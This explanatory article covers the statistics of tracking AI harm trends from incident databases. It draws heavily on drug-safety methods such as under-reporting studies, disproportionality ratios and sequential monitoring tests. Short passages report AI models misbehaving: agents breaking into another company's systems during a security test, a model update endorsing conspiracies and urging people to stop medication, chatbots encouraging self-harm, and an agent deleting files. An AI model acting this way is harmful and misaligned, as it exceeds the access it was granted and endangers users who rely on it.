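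In the Time article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reported that AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Using MIT's classifications, he also reported that incidents involving malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while incidents arising from people's interactions with AI, such as chatbot-induced delusions, rose. According to Stanford HAI's latest AI Index, the AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, and the OECD monitor's six-month average had reached 326 incidents a month by January 2026.

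Starting the comparison in 2022 may exaggerate some of this growth. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, found that the AI Incident Database took in fewer reports that year, which they attributed to data collection rather than a real decline in incidents. Editors may have filled some of the gap since, but an eightfold rise is weaker evidence when the starting year was unusually low.

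The people who run these databases are cautious about the trends. Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. MIT says the patterns in its tracker are indicative and need further analysis, because reporting is voluntary and its language model misclassifies some incidents. MIT also says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with expert reviewers. If MIT switches models, it will have to relabel the old entries too, or they won't be comparable with the new ones.

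Stanford HAI found a "sharp increase" in incidents in the OECD's data, but the OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Dividing by AI news is a sensible way to allow for journalists' growing interest in AI, though news is a poor measure of exposure. A year full of product launches and investment stories would lower the share even if AI had become more harmful per use. Still, the falling share shows that AI news has grown faster than incident coverage, which is one more reason not to read the rising count as a rising harm rate.

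### Estimating harm and exposure separately

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* proposes a way to use public data to separate harm from exposure. The analyst first writes a monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For chatbots and self-harm, the question is in how many conversations per year a chatbot encourages self-harm, or fails to discourage it, when US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

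The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure in each of two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those are insufficient, asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. Incident databases provide only a lower bound on harm. The analyst assigns the result the same confidence as the weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure.

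Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm rate, and the two trends together determine the verdict.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm rate rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm rate falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If the analyst cannot establish one of the trends, the verdict is "unclassifiable". The categories describe only the direction of each trend, so total harm can be large and growing when the verdict is "mitigating" if exposure grows faster than the harm rate falls.

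### Chatbots and self-harm

No public source counts the conversations relevant to the self-harm question, so the researchers estimated them. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, took the roughly 18% who live in the United States, and used OpenAI's share of chatbot web traffic to scale the figure up to include other companies' chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent, which gave an estimated exposure of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

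They estimated harm from the grades OpenAI published for its models' answers to difficult test conversations. They took the share of undesired answers to be about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying each month's conversations by that month's share gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the harm rate fell from 60% to 33%, about 0.56 of its earlier level. The verdict was "mitigating".

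The fall in the harm rate comes almost entirely from OpenAI's test grades. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired answers, so dividing harm by exposure gives that same share, averaged over the year. User numbers affect the rate only by giving busier months more weight in the average. The test conversations are also unrepresentative of ordinary use. The case is good evidence that ChatGPT improved on OpenAI's test, but much weaker evidence about the harm rate across all chatbots.

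Comparing whole years also hides most of the change the estimates imply. The same inputs give about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024, roughly 140,000 in July 2025 and about 29,000 in December 2025. The yearly total rose even though the weekly number ended slightly below where it started. The researchers acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a rise and reversal within a period.

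### Why the verdict gets only 58.6%

The framework gives "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. These weights come from a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for the four harm and exposure estimates from their uncertainty ranges and classifies each draw. The researchers judged that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two (its 95% range runs from half the estimate to double it) and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5.

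The harm rate falls while exposure rises in about 82% of the draws, and both rise in about 14%. In nearly all the rest, the harm rate changes by less than about 5%, which the framework treats as flat. An adjustment then lowers the weights when the direction varies across draws. It subtracts the 14% from the 82%, which leaves just under 69% using unrounded figures, and splits this in the original proportions into about 59% for "mitigating" and 10% for "escalating". The rest is assigned to "unclassifiable".

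Under the framework's own assumptions, the probability that the harm rate fell is about 84%, not 58.6%. The adjustment keeps a nearly even result from looking firm, but it penalises the same disagreement twice, first by splitting the draws between verdicts and then by moving some of them to "unclassifiable".

The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although in this case the researchers calculated harm from exposure. If they overestimated the number of conversations, they overestimated harm by the same proportion, and the error cancels out in the harm rate. If the factor of two for harm already includes the exposure error, removing this shared error would raise the weight for "mitigating" to about 80%.

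Even so, the method has little power with estimates this rough. Under the published uncertainty factors, the 95% range for the change in the harm rate runs from an 82% fall to a 73% rise. The method would have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the 5% significance level only if the harm rate rose about fivefold or fell to about a fifth. The uncertainty factors are judgments, since the researchers offer no formal way to choose them.

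### When a stable bias cancels

The framework relies on a stable bias cancelling when an analyst compares two periods. The bias from incomplete reporting cancels if the reporting probability stays the same, and the error in an exposure estimate cancels if the estimate is always too low by the same proportion.

But the reporting probability can easily change. The framework has six stages that a harm must pass to enter a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's role, keep a record and tell someone who reports it. The report must then be picked up by the database and judged to be within scope. The chances of passing each stage multiply, so if each rose by just 8% relative to its earlier level, the count would rise by about 59% with no change in harm. That is more than the increase in the AI Incident Database's count from 2024 to 2025.

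The self-harm case suggests that reporting changed. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose by a factor of six, while estimated harmful conversations rose by a factor of only 1.7. If the estimates are right, a harmful conversation became about 3.6 times as likely to lead to an entry. Among individual cases alone, the figure is about 1.8, but there were two such cases in one year and six in the next, so that difference could be due to chance.

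A change in the mix of harms can also keep the bias from canceling out, even if every reporting probability stays fixed. Suppose a database records 10% of dramatic harms and 1% of quiet ones. In the first year there are 500 of each, so it records 50 dramatic harms and 5 quiet ones, or 55 in all. In the second year dramatic harms fall to 300 and quiet ones rise to 1,500, so it records 30 and 15, or 45 in all. The count has fallen by 18% even though total harm has risen by 80%.

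A change in which chatbots people use also affects the self-harm estimate, which applies ChatGPT's grades to every chatbot. OpenAI's share of use was falling, so any error from applying those grades to other chatbots had more effect in 2025 than in 2024. If the other chatbots, about a third of use in 2025, had not improved, the overall harm rate would still have fallen from 60%, but to about 42% instead of 33%.

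### Cases without a usable denominator

The framework also yielded a verdict of "mitigating" for self-driving cars, where companies publish mileage. It yielded no verdict in three other cases. For cyberattacks and investment scams, the main difficulty is that the exposure is unknown, because attackers do not report their attempts and failed attacks rarely leave a public record.

The first case concerned data breaches caused by AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. In yearly reports by Verizon, a telecoms company, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. But Verizon did not know the size of most of the firms involved, and a different set of organisations supplies its data each year. The researchers concluded that the fall was probably noise.

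The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition for each year from 2022 to 2024. The AI Incident Database had six matching entries for 2022 and six for 2024, but the estimated number of people harmed rose from 6 in 2022 to between 15 and 71 in 2024. The only available total for searches was about 60,000, run by seven federal agencies over several years. State and local police, who run most of the searches, publish no comparable figure. The researchers could not settle on even a rough number of wrongful arrests.

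Deepfake investment scams show how much the trend in a harm rate can depend on the measure of exposure. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The number of US adults online was stable at about 249 million, so complaints per person rose by about half. But by one industry estimate, deepfake fraud attempts against call centres grew 14-fold over the same period. If investment scams grew as fast, complaints per attempt fell by about 90%. Each attempt could have become less likely to succeed even as each person became more likely to lose money. A company testing its scam filters would want the rate per attempt, while a regulator asking whether the public is safer would want the rate per person. The researchers thought attempts had probably grown faster than losses, but their figures were not good enough for them to say so with confidence.

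### Harms that leave no discrete incident

Some harms rarely appear in incident databases because no single event marks them. Li and colleagues give the example of lost human creativity and critical thinking, which researchers could measure only over months or years. One of their two sources defines an incident as a sudden event, which all but excludes such harms. Simon Mylius, who works on MIT's tracker, told Booth that erosion of privacy and rights can look minor in any single incident but add up to significant harm.

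In other cases individuals are harmed, but the harm is hard to connect to AI. One hypothetical case in the framework is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Paeth and colleagues describe harms that may not be visible in any one person's experience, such as a recommendation system that shows election-fraud claims mostly to people who already doubt the result. Their database includes such cases, but they are among the hardest to compare with other incidents.

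Incident databases also miss private harms. There were an estimated 4 million harmful conversations about self-harm in 2025, and the AI Incident Database has 12 matching entries, or about three per million conversations. Most of those conversations probably had no outcome that a journalist could have reported.

A harm can also be too common for an incident database to measure. Booth cites an estimate that the chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in December 2025. That rate would yield about 160,000 images a day, about 17 times the 9,218 incidents in the OECD monitor. Even a perfect editor could record the episode only as a handful of entries, and the count would barely change if the number of images doubled. For harms this widespread or private, the framework's researchers recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

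## Under-reporting and changes in who reports

Nobody has measured what share of AI harms ends up in a database, but researchers have measured the equivalent for drug side effects. They closely monitor patients in a hospital or general practice, record the side effects, and count how many were also reported to the authorities. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82% to 98%.

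Serious harms are under-reported only slightly less often. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median under-reporting rate was still 85%. Reporting rates also vary widely from place to place. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which the national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4%. At one Australian hospital, staff filed reports for 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

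Steady under-reporting doesn't distort a trend, but it leaves fewer cases to count, which lowers power. Changes in reporting can distort the trend itself.

### The cost of steady under-reporting

Suppose a harm occurs about 1,000 times a year. The table repeats the earlier comparison of two yearly counts, using the number of reports that would remain at Hazell and Shakir's median under-reporting rate and at each end of their middle range.

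| Share of harms reported | Reports a year | Smallest detectable rise |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 13% |
| 18% | 180 | 32% |
| 6% | 60 | 58% |
| 2% | 20 | 108% |

When 6% of incidents are reported, reports must rise from 60 to about 95 before the test can reliably detect the change. If the harm rose by 30%, the test would detect it only about a third of the time.

Under-reporting reduces statistical power less when the true level of harm varies a lot from year to year. If that level varies by 30% a year, reducing the share reported from 100% to 6% only increases the smallest detectable rise from about 230% to about 250%.

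Persuading more people to report increases statistical power in the long run, but the resulting rise in reports can be mistaken for a rise in harm.

### When reporting changes

Suppose the share of cases reported rises from 6% to 9% while the number of cases stays at 1,000 a year. Reports would rise by 50%, from 60 to 90, and a significance test would signal a rise about 70% of the time.

The same change can hide a real fall in harm. If a safety measure cut the harm by a third while the reporting rate rose from 6% to 9%, the database would receive 60 reports in both years. If the reporting rate instead fell from 6% to 4%, a 50% increase in harm would not change the count.

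Changes in reporting can also affect the count more when the reporting probability is low. If people already report 90% of harms, better reporting can increase the count by 11% at most. If they report 6%, it could increase the count nearly 17-fold. Heavily under-reported series are weak both because they contain few cases and because a small absolute change in reporting habits can change the count a lot.

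Drug reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grew by an average of 11.3% a year from 2000 to 2010, according to HealthExec's *AIM*, a news story on a study by Weiss-Smith and colleagues. That rate would nearly triple the total in a decade. Lexchin (2015), in *Why are there deadly drugs?*, says reports of serious reactions rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. Growth in use can't explain most of that rise, but the count alone does not show whether drugs became more dangerous or people became more willing to report.

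### What moves drug reporting

In one study that Aung and colleagues describe, physicians were most likely to report serious, previously unknown reactions to new drugs, and 76% gave "already well known" as a reason for not reporting a reaction. Reporting can therefore fall as a side effect becomes familiar, even if it stays just as common. The same could happen with AI incidents if journalists stop covering a kind of failure once their readers have heard of it.

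The best-known version of this pattern is the Weber effect, in which reports about a new drug climb until about the end of its second year on the market and then decline. An analyst who compared the second year with the fourth could mistake the decline for an improvement in safety. Later studies have often failed to find the pattern. *Little evidence of Weber effect in US FAERS* (2014) summarises an analysis of 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010, and *Diverging Safety Signals* found the effect for only one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Analysts therefore have no standard curve to subtract, which makes it harder to correct for novelty.

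Publicity and official warnings can increase reports too, which drug-safety researchers call stimulated reporting. In France, reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after warnings about it in 2001, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. The effect can also spread to related products. After the FDA issued an alert about one cholesterol-lowering statin, the agency received many more reports of rhabdomyolysis linked to statins in general.

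That last example comes from Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014). Their paper, *Stimulated Reporting*, also tested whether large jumps are typical. It covered 100 drugs that had been the subject of an FDA alert. For 43 of them, the researchers could also assign a sham alert, dated five quarters before the real one, when nothing had happened. Reports about the typical drug rose by 5% from the year before the real alert to the year after it, and by 30% around the sham alert, though the difference was not statistically significant. Reports rose by at least 50% for twelve of the 43 drugs after the real alert, and also for twelve after the sham one. The researchers concluded that alerts do not significantly affect most reporting.

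That conclusion is probably too strong. The sham alert was set five quarters before the real one, so the year after it was also the year before the real alert. The FDA presumably issues many alerts because reports are already climbing, which makes that year a poor baseline. Reports of the specific reaction named in each alert fit this explanation. They typically rose by 59% in the year after the sham alert, then fell by about 5% in the year after the real one. The study shows that reporting does not usually speed up after an alert, but it can't rule out that reports would have fallen further without one. Most of the researchers worked for AdverseEvents, a company with its own platform for analysing FDA reports, so they had an interest in finding the data sound.

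Smaller studies have found that some warnings increase reporting and others don't. Hoffman and colleagues cite Italian data in which three out of four regulatory warnings led to more reports. Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020), in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, looked at 11 substances that European regulators had added to a public list of medicines under extra monitoring. They found no immediate jump in reports for any of the substances, but found evidence of a gradual increase. A gradual increase is a bigger problem for trend analysis than a sudden jump because it looks just like a slow rise in harm.

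Warnings can also change how quickly people report. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* found that the median delay between a reaction to the antibiotic telithromycin and the report to the FDA fell from about 328 days to 16 after an advisory. Suppose every reaction had the median delay and the number of reactions never changed. In the year after the advisory, the FDA would receive about 85% more reports than usual, because late reports of old reactions would arrive alongside prompt reports of new ones. The count would drop back to normal the following year, which would look like an improvement.

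Lawsuits may also increase reporting. Hoffman and colleagues include reports connected with litigation in their definition of stimulated reporting, but they do not estimate how many there are.

Several of these causes often act at once. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults* found that US and EU reports of suicidal behaviour among young people on a common class of antidepressants kept rising for years after regulators first issued warnings. Possible reasons include media attention, online reporting and a broader EU definition of "side effect" that took effect in 2012. Each would raise the count even if the drugs were no more dangerous than before.

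### What companies say about known AI incidents

There is no AI equivalent of the hospital studies, in which researchers find the harms first and then check the reports. The closest substitute is to take incidents that are already public and check whether the companies involved mention them. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched the companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, for the 12 months after each incident.

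Only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%, appeared in the filings as identifiable events. Three more appeared only through a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or an investigation. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language about similar technologies or harms, and for the remaining 22 the researchers found nothing relevant.

Every incident in the sample had already attracted public attention, and US law requires companies to tell investors only about matters that a reasonable investor would consider important, so these figures do not mean that 99% of AI harms go unreported. The few incidents that reached the filings mostly had financial or legal consequences, including losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business. A rise in disclosed incidents could therefore mean that incidents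 had become more expensive for companies without becoming more frequent.

The study found no sign that companies disclosed severe incidents more often than minor ones, but it had little power to detect such a difference. With only seven disclosures of any kind, the test had a 23% chance of detecting a threefold difference and a 56% chance of detecting a fivefold one. Chincholikar and Chawla acknowledge this and treat the result as exploratory. They also offer their figures as a baseline for judging future reporting laws, but a repeat study of the same size could reliably detect an increase only if the average number of identifiable incidents rose from 4 to about 16.

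A larger study using a different method reached a similar figure. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents from three databases to company filings and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk in general terms for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes.

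General warnings about AI have become common. Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from UK listed companies. The share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, yet only seven of the reports disclosed a harm. Anyone who used risk warnings to measure harm would find a large increase, but most of it would reflect a change in what companies write about.

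### What happens when companies search

A deliberate search can change a count faster than publicity does. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The number was far larger than the public record suggested. Many of the incidents came from internal tests, including some in which testers were trying to make the models misbehave, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm.

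The jump is almost no evidence of whether models were getting worse, because the companies found the incidents while assessing and investigating their models. The total also depends on how much testing the companies do. Mills notes that they conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If 5% of 400,000 runs went wrong, that would be 20,000 incidents, and a company that doubled its testing would find 40,000 without any change in its models.

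The search does show how incomplete an earlier record can be. If a company knew of 50 such incidents and a search of the same period, using the same definition, found 20,000, the original record would have contained 0.25% of them, compared with the 6% of drug side effects that are typically reported. Plotting the old and new incidents together by date of discovery would also be a mistake, because nearly all the new ones would appear in the month of the search.

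One company's disclosure can also lead others to look for similar incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after an OpenAI security test compromised another AI company's systems in the summer of 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The statin alert had a similar effect on reports about related drugs. A cluster of disclosures within a few weeks may therefore consist of older incidents that came to light together.

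### New legal duties

A law that requires companies to report incidents is meant to raise the reporting probability, so it creates a measurement break. European drug law shows that such a break can be hard to date. A 2012 reform allowed patients throughout the EU to report side effects directly, and patients supplied 9% of reports in 2014 (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023, *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*). If all of those reports were additional, they increased the total by about 10%.

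The reform also changed companies' duty to forward reports of non-serious reactions to the EU's database, with a transition period until 2018. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* found that German reports about ADHD drugs rose between 2017 and 2018 and identified the reform as the probable cause. Earlier analyses by the same group found that reports from consumers and reports of non-serious reactions accounted for most of the increase. An analyst who started a new series in 2012 would have missed the break five years later. Separating serious from non-serious reports would have been a better precaution.

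AI companies face similar changes, and the laws differ in what they cover. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes many hiring and credit-scoring systems, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the Act does not require public disclosure. In October 2026, Chincholikar and Chawla still described their figures as a baseline from before these reporting rules.

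Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These are mainly incidents involving death, injury or an increased risk of catastrophe. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

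Because reporting thresholds differ, the same event could be counted in Europe but not in California. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in 2026, OpenAI notified the EU authorities. Californian officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that even the European report may have been optional. If companies report whenever they are in doubt, the count will partly measure their caution, and it could fall once regulators clarify what the law requires.

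A disclosure rule can also make reports less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues write that after the Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to disclose cyber risks regardless of how exposed they were, and the link between those disclosures and later breaches weakened.

A reporting duty makes trends much easier to detect, but only after the share of incidents reported has settled. Suppose 200 serious AI incidents occur each year and 5% of them become known. A new law raises that share to 40%, and the count jumps from 10 to 80. Even if the number of incidents halved at the same time, the count would still rise from 10 to 40. But once the share is steady at 40%, the smallest detectable rise is about 49%, compared with 160% with 10 reports a year.

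Outsiders will get that benefit only if the authorities publish usable totals. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised summary each year from 2027. The high threshold may keep the yearly counts small, and if they are below ten, even a doubling from one year to the next would usually be indistinguishable from chance.

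## Finding warning signs in incident reports, and how often to look

Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, or what share of its side effects people reported, so they compare drugs with one another. If liver damage makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all the others, they investigate. This approach, called disproportionality analysis, needs no measure of exposure, which makes it attractive for AI. But it compares products rather than years, so it can miss a harm that is growing across all of them.

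### Comparing products without knowing their use

The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio. It is the share of one product's reports that concern a particular harm, divided by the same share for all other products.

| | Self-harm reports | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chatbot | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| All other chatbots | 50 | 2,000 | 2.5% |

The ratio is 10% divided by 2.5%, or 4, with a 95% range of about 2.4 to 6.6. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common rule for flagging a product: at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic (a measure of how far the table departs from chance) of at least 4. The chi-square statistic here is about 31, so the chatbot easily meets the rule for flagging.

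If the chatbot had twice as many users, or if its users were twice as likely to report any problem, both the 20 and the 200 would double and the ratio would stay at 4. Publicity about self-harm would still distort the ratio, because it would raise the 20 by a much larger proportion than the 200.

Ratios based on very few reports are erratic, so many analysts use Bayesian versions that pull them towards 1. One such measure, the information component, compares the observed number of reports with the number expected if the product and the harm were unrelated. A common version adds half a report to both numbers, divides the observed number by the expected one, and takes the logarithm. When one report is observed and 0.1 expected, adding the half report lowers the ratio from 10 to 2.5. In the chatbot example, with 20 reports observed and 6.4 expected, the ratio falls only from 3.1 to 3.0.

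A high ratio is a reason to read the reports, but it doesn't estimate risk. Cutroneo and colleagues know of no regulatory action based solely on a published disproportionality analysis. The ratio calls for caution partly because it also depends on complaints unrelated to the harm. If the company in the example fixed a billing fault and its other complaints fell from 180 to 80, self-harm would make up 20% of its reports and the ratio would double to 8, even though the number of self-harm reports had not changed.

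The growing share of fraud and manipulation in MIT's tracker has the same weakness. That share could grow even if those incidents were becoming less common, as long as other incidents were falling faster.

### Industry-wide trends and masking

Suppose every chatbot becomes more dangerous and self-harm reports double for each one, while other complaints stay the same. The chatbot in the example now has 40 self-harm reports out of 220, and the others have 100 out of 2,050. The proportional reporting ratio falls from 4 to 3.7. The reporting odds ratio, a related measure that divides self-harm reports by other reports instead of by all reports, stays at 4.3. If all complaints doubled, neither measure would change. An analyst who followed only these ratios would not see that self-harm reports had doubled.

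A heavily reported product can also hide a problem in another one, which drug-safety researchers call masking. Suppose the database adds a chatbot with 1,000 reports, 300 of them about self-harm. The comparison group now has 350 self-harm reports out of 3,000, or 11.7%. The original chatbot's ratio falls from 4 to 0.86, so it looks slightly safer than the comparison group, even though its own reports haven't changed.

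Masking can be severe in real data. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* examined reports of bone death in the FDA's database, using as controls 34 drugs that should have shown no link to the condition. The controls' median reporting odds ratio was 0.16, when an unbiased comparison would have given about 1. Certain bone drugs and HIV drugs accounted for 58% of the cases, and the HIV drugs were the subject of lawsuits. Removing every report that named any of these drugs as a suspect raised the controls' median to 0.38, and removing steroids as well raised it to 0.44.

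Such cases may be unusual. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* notes that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. But AI databases are much smaller, and ChatGPT accounted for about two-thirds of chatbot use in the 2025 estimate described earlier. An analyst studying a smaller chatbot should therefore calculate its ratio with and without ChatGPT in the comparison group.

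### RotaShield and rofecoxib

Two drug-safety cases show what kinds of harm are easy to detect from reports. RotaShield was a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. A few vaccinated infants in its trials developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated infants was not statistically significant, but health authorities recommended monitoring for the condition. A search term for it was added to the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports from patients, doctors and manufacturers.

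The FDA approved RotaShield in August 1998. By 7 July 1999 there were 15 reported cases, and the authorities suspended its use. The manufacturer withdrew it that October, by which time confirmed cases had risen to 101, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*. A national case-control study, rather than the 15 reports, provided proof by finding a higher risk 3 to 14 days after vaccination.

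The painkiller rofecoxib was sold from May 1999 until its manufacturer withdrew it in September 2004, and more than 80 million people took it. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* reports that it caused 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients in a clinical trial. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* puts the RotaShield vaccine's extra risk of intussusception at about one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. Rofecoxib's extra risk was about 160 times as high, yet it stayed on sale for more than five years.

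The main difference was how easily a doctor could connect a case to the product. The risk of intussusception rose more than 30-fold between 3 and 7 days after the first dose of RotaShield, so the vaccine caused at least 29 of every 30 cases in that period. Heart attacks are common and have many other causes. If a drug raises their rate by half, two out of three heart attacks among its users would have happened anyway, so a doctor has little reason to report any one case.

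In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) investigated whether routine medical records could have revealed the danger sooner, using a European project with records of more than 30 million patients. Cutroneo and colleagues report that such records could have revealed the link about four years before spontaneous reports did. That estimate relies on hindsight, because researchers now know which drug and which harm to check. In 2000, analysts would have had to pick this pair out of thousands, some of which might have produced false alarms.

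### Which AI harms resemble each case

AI harms that resemble the RotaShield case are distinctive, happen soon after use and have few other explanations. Examples are an AI note-taker that inserts false drug use into a medical record, or an agent that deletes a company's files. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from April 2025. After OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model behind ChatGPT, users posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The model's behavior had changed suddenly for users of all kinds, and anyone could reproduce the change.

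Harms that resemble the rofecoxib case are increases in something already common, such as fraud, depression or unfair rejection by employers. If deepfakes caused 5% of the roughly 73,000 investment-fraud complaints the FBI received in 2025, that would be about 3,650, but many of the victims would not know that AI was involved. Finding such an effect requires comparing people who were exposed with similar people who were not.

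Some harms belong to both groups. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages a suicide is distinctive, and one is enough to justify an investigation. But if months of chatbot use slightly raised the suicide rate, most of the extra deaths might leave no such transcript. Dai, Raji and colleagues contrast the quick response to the April update with the response to reports of ChatGPT users who developed "spiritual delusions" over weeks. National magazines covered those reports, but no comparable action followed. The researchers suggest that the problem was harder to fix, and that individual stories are less persuasive than a visible pattern.

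### The cost of looking every month

An analyst who wants an early warning will check the data often, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed, twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% significance level have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of producing at least one false alarm. If the analyst follows 20 kinds of harm, that makes 240 tests and about 12 false alarms a year.

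Tests on a running total overlap, so they produce fewer false alarms than tests on separate data, but twelve of them still give about a one-in-five chance of at least one false alarm. Testing many combinations of product and harm raises that chance further. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug-safety studies, most of which did not deal adequately with multiple testing.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With twelve tests, each must then meet a level of about 0.4%. For two counts that average 100, the smallest detectable rise grows from 44% to about 59%.

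Sequential tests waste less information because they take account of the overlap between looks. The one most closely associated with vaccine safety is the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT, which the statistician Martin Kulldorff and colleagues published in 2011. Earlier tests of this type required the analyst to choose in advance the size of rise to look for. The maxSPRT uses whatever size best fits the data so far. If *c* is the number of cases to date and *μ* is the number expected by then, the test statistic for *c* above *μ* is

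*c* ln(*c*/*μ*) − (*c* − *μ*).

Suppose a harm averages 10 cases a year and the analyst checks continuously for a rise. Setting the alarm threshold at about 3.47 keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5%. For each date, the table compares the number of cases that would trigger the alarm with the number needed if the analyst tested only on that date.

| Time | Expected cases | Cases needed, maxSPRT | Cases needed, one planned look |
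|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 months | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| 9 months | 7.5 | 16 | 13 |
| 12 months | 10 | 20 | 16 |

If the true rate doubled to 20 a year, one test at the end of the year would detect the increase 84% of the time. The maxSPRT would detect it only about two-thirds of the time, but in more than a third of cases it would signal within six months. The analyst would have to keep monitoring for more than a year to regain the lost power.

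A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better suited to monitoring with no fixed end date. It adds up small excesses that would not be significant in any one month. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give the formula for detecting a rise as

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ*₀ − *k*),

where *x*ₜ is this month's count, *μ*₀ is the usual count and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. Take a harm that averages 10 cases a month, with *k* set to 2 and *h* to 9. Counts of 14, 15, 14 and 15 give sums of 2, 5, 7 and 10, so the alarm sounds in the fourth month. A separate test of each month would need a count of at least 16 and would have missed the rise.

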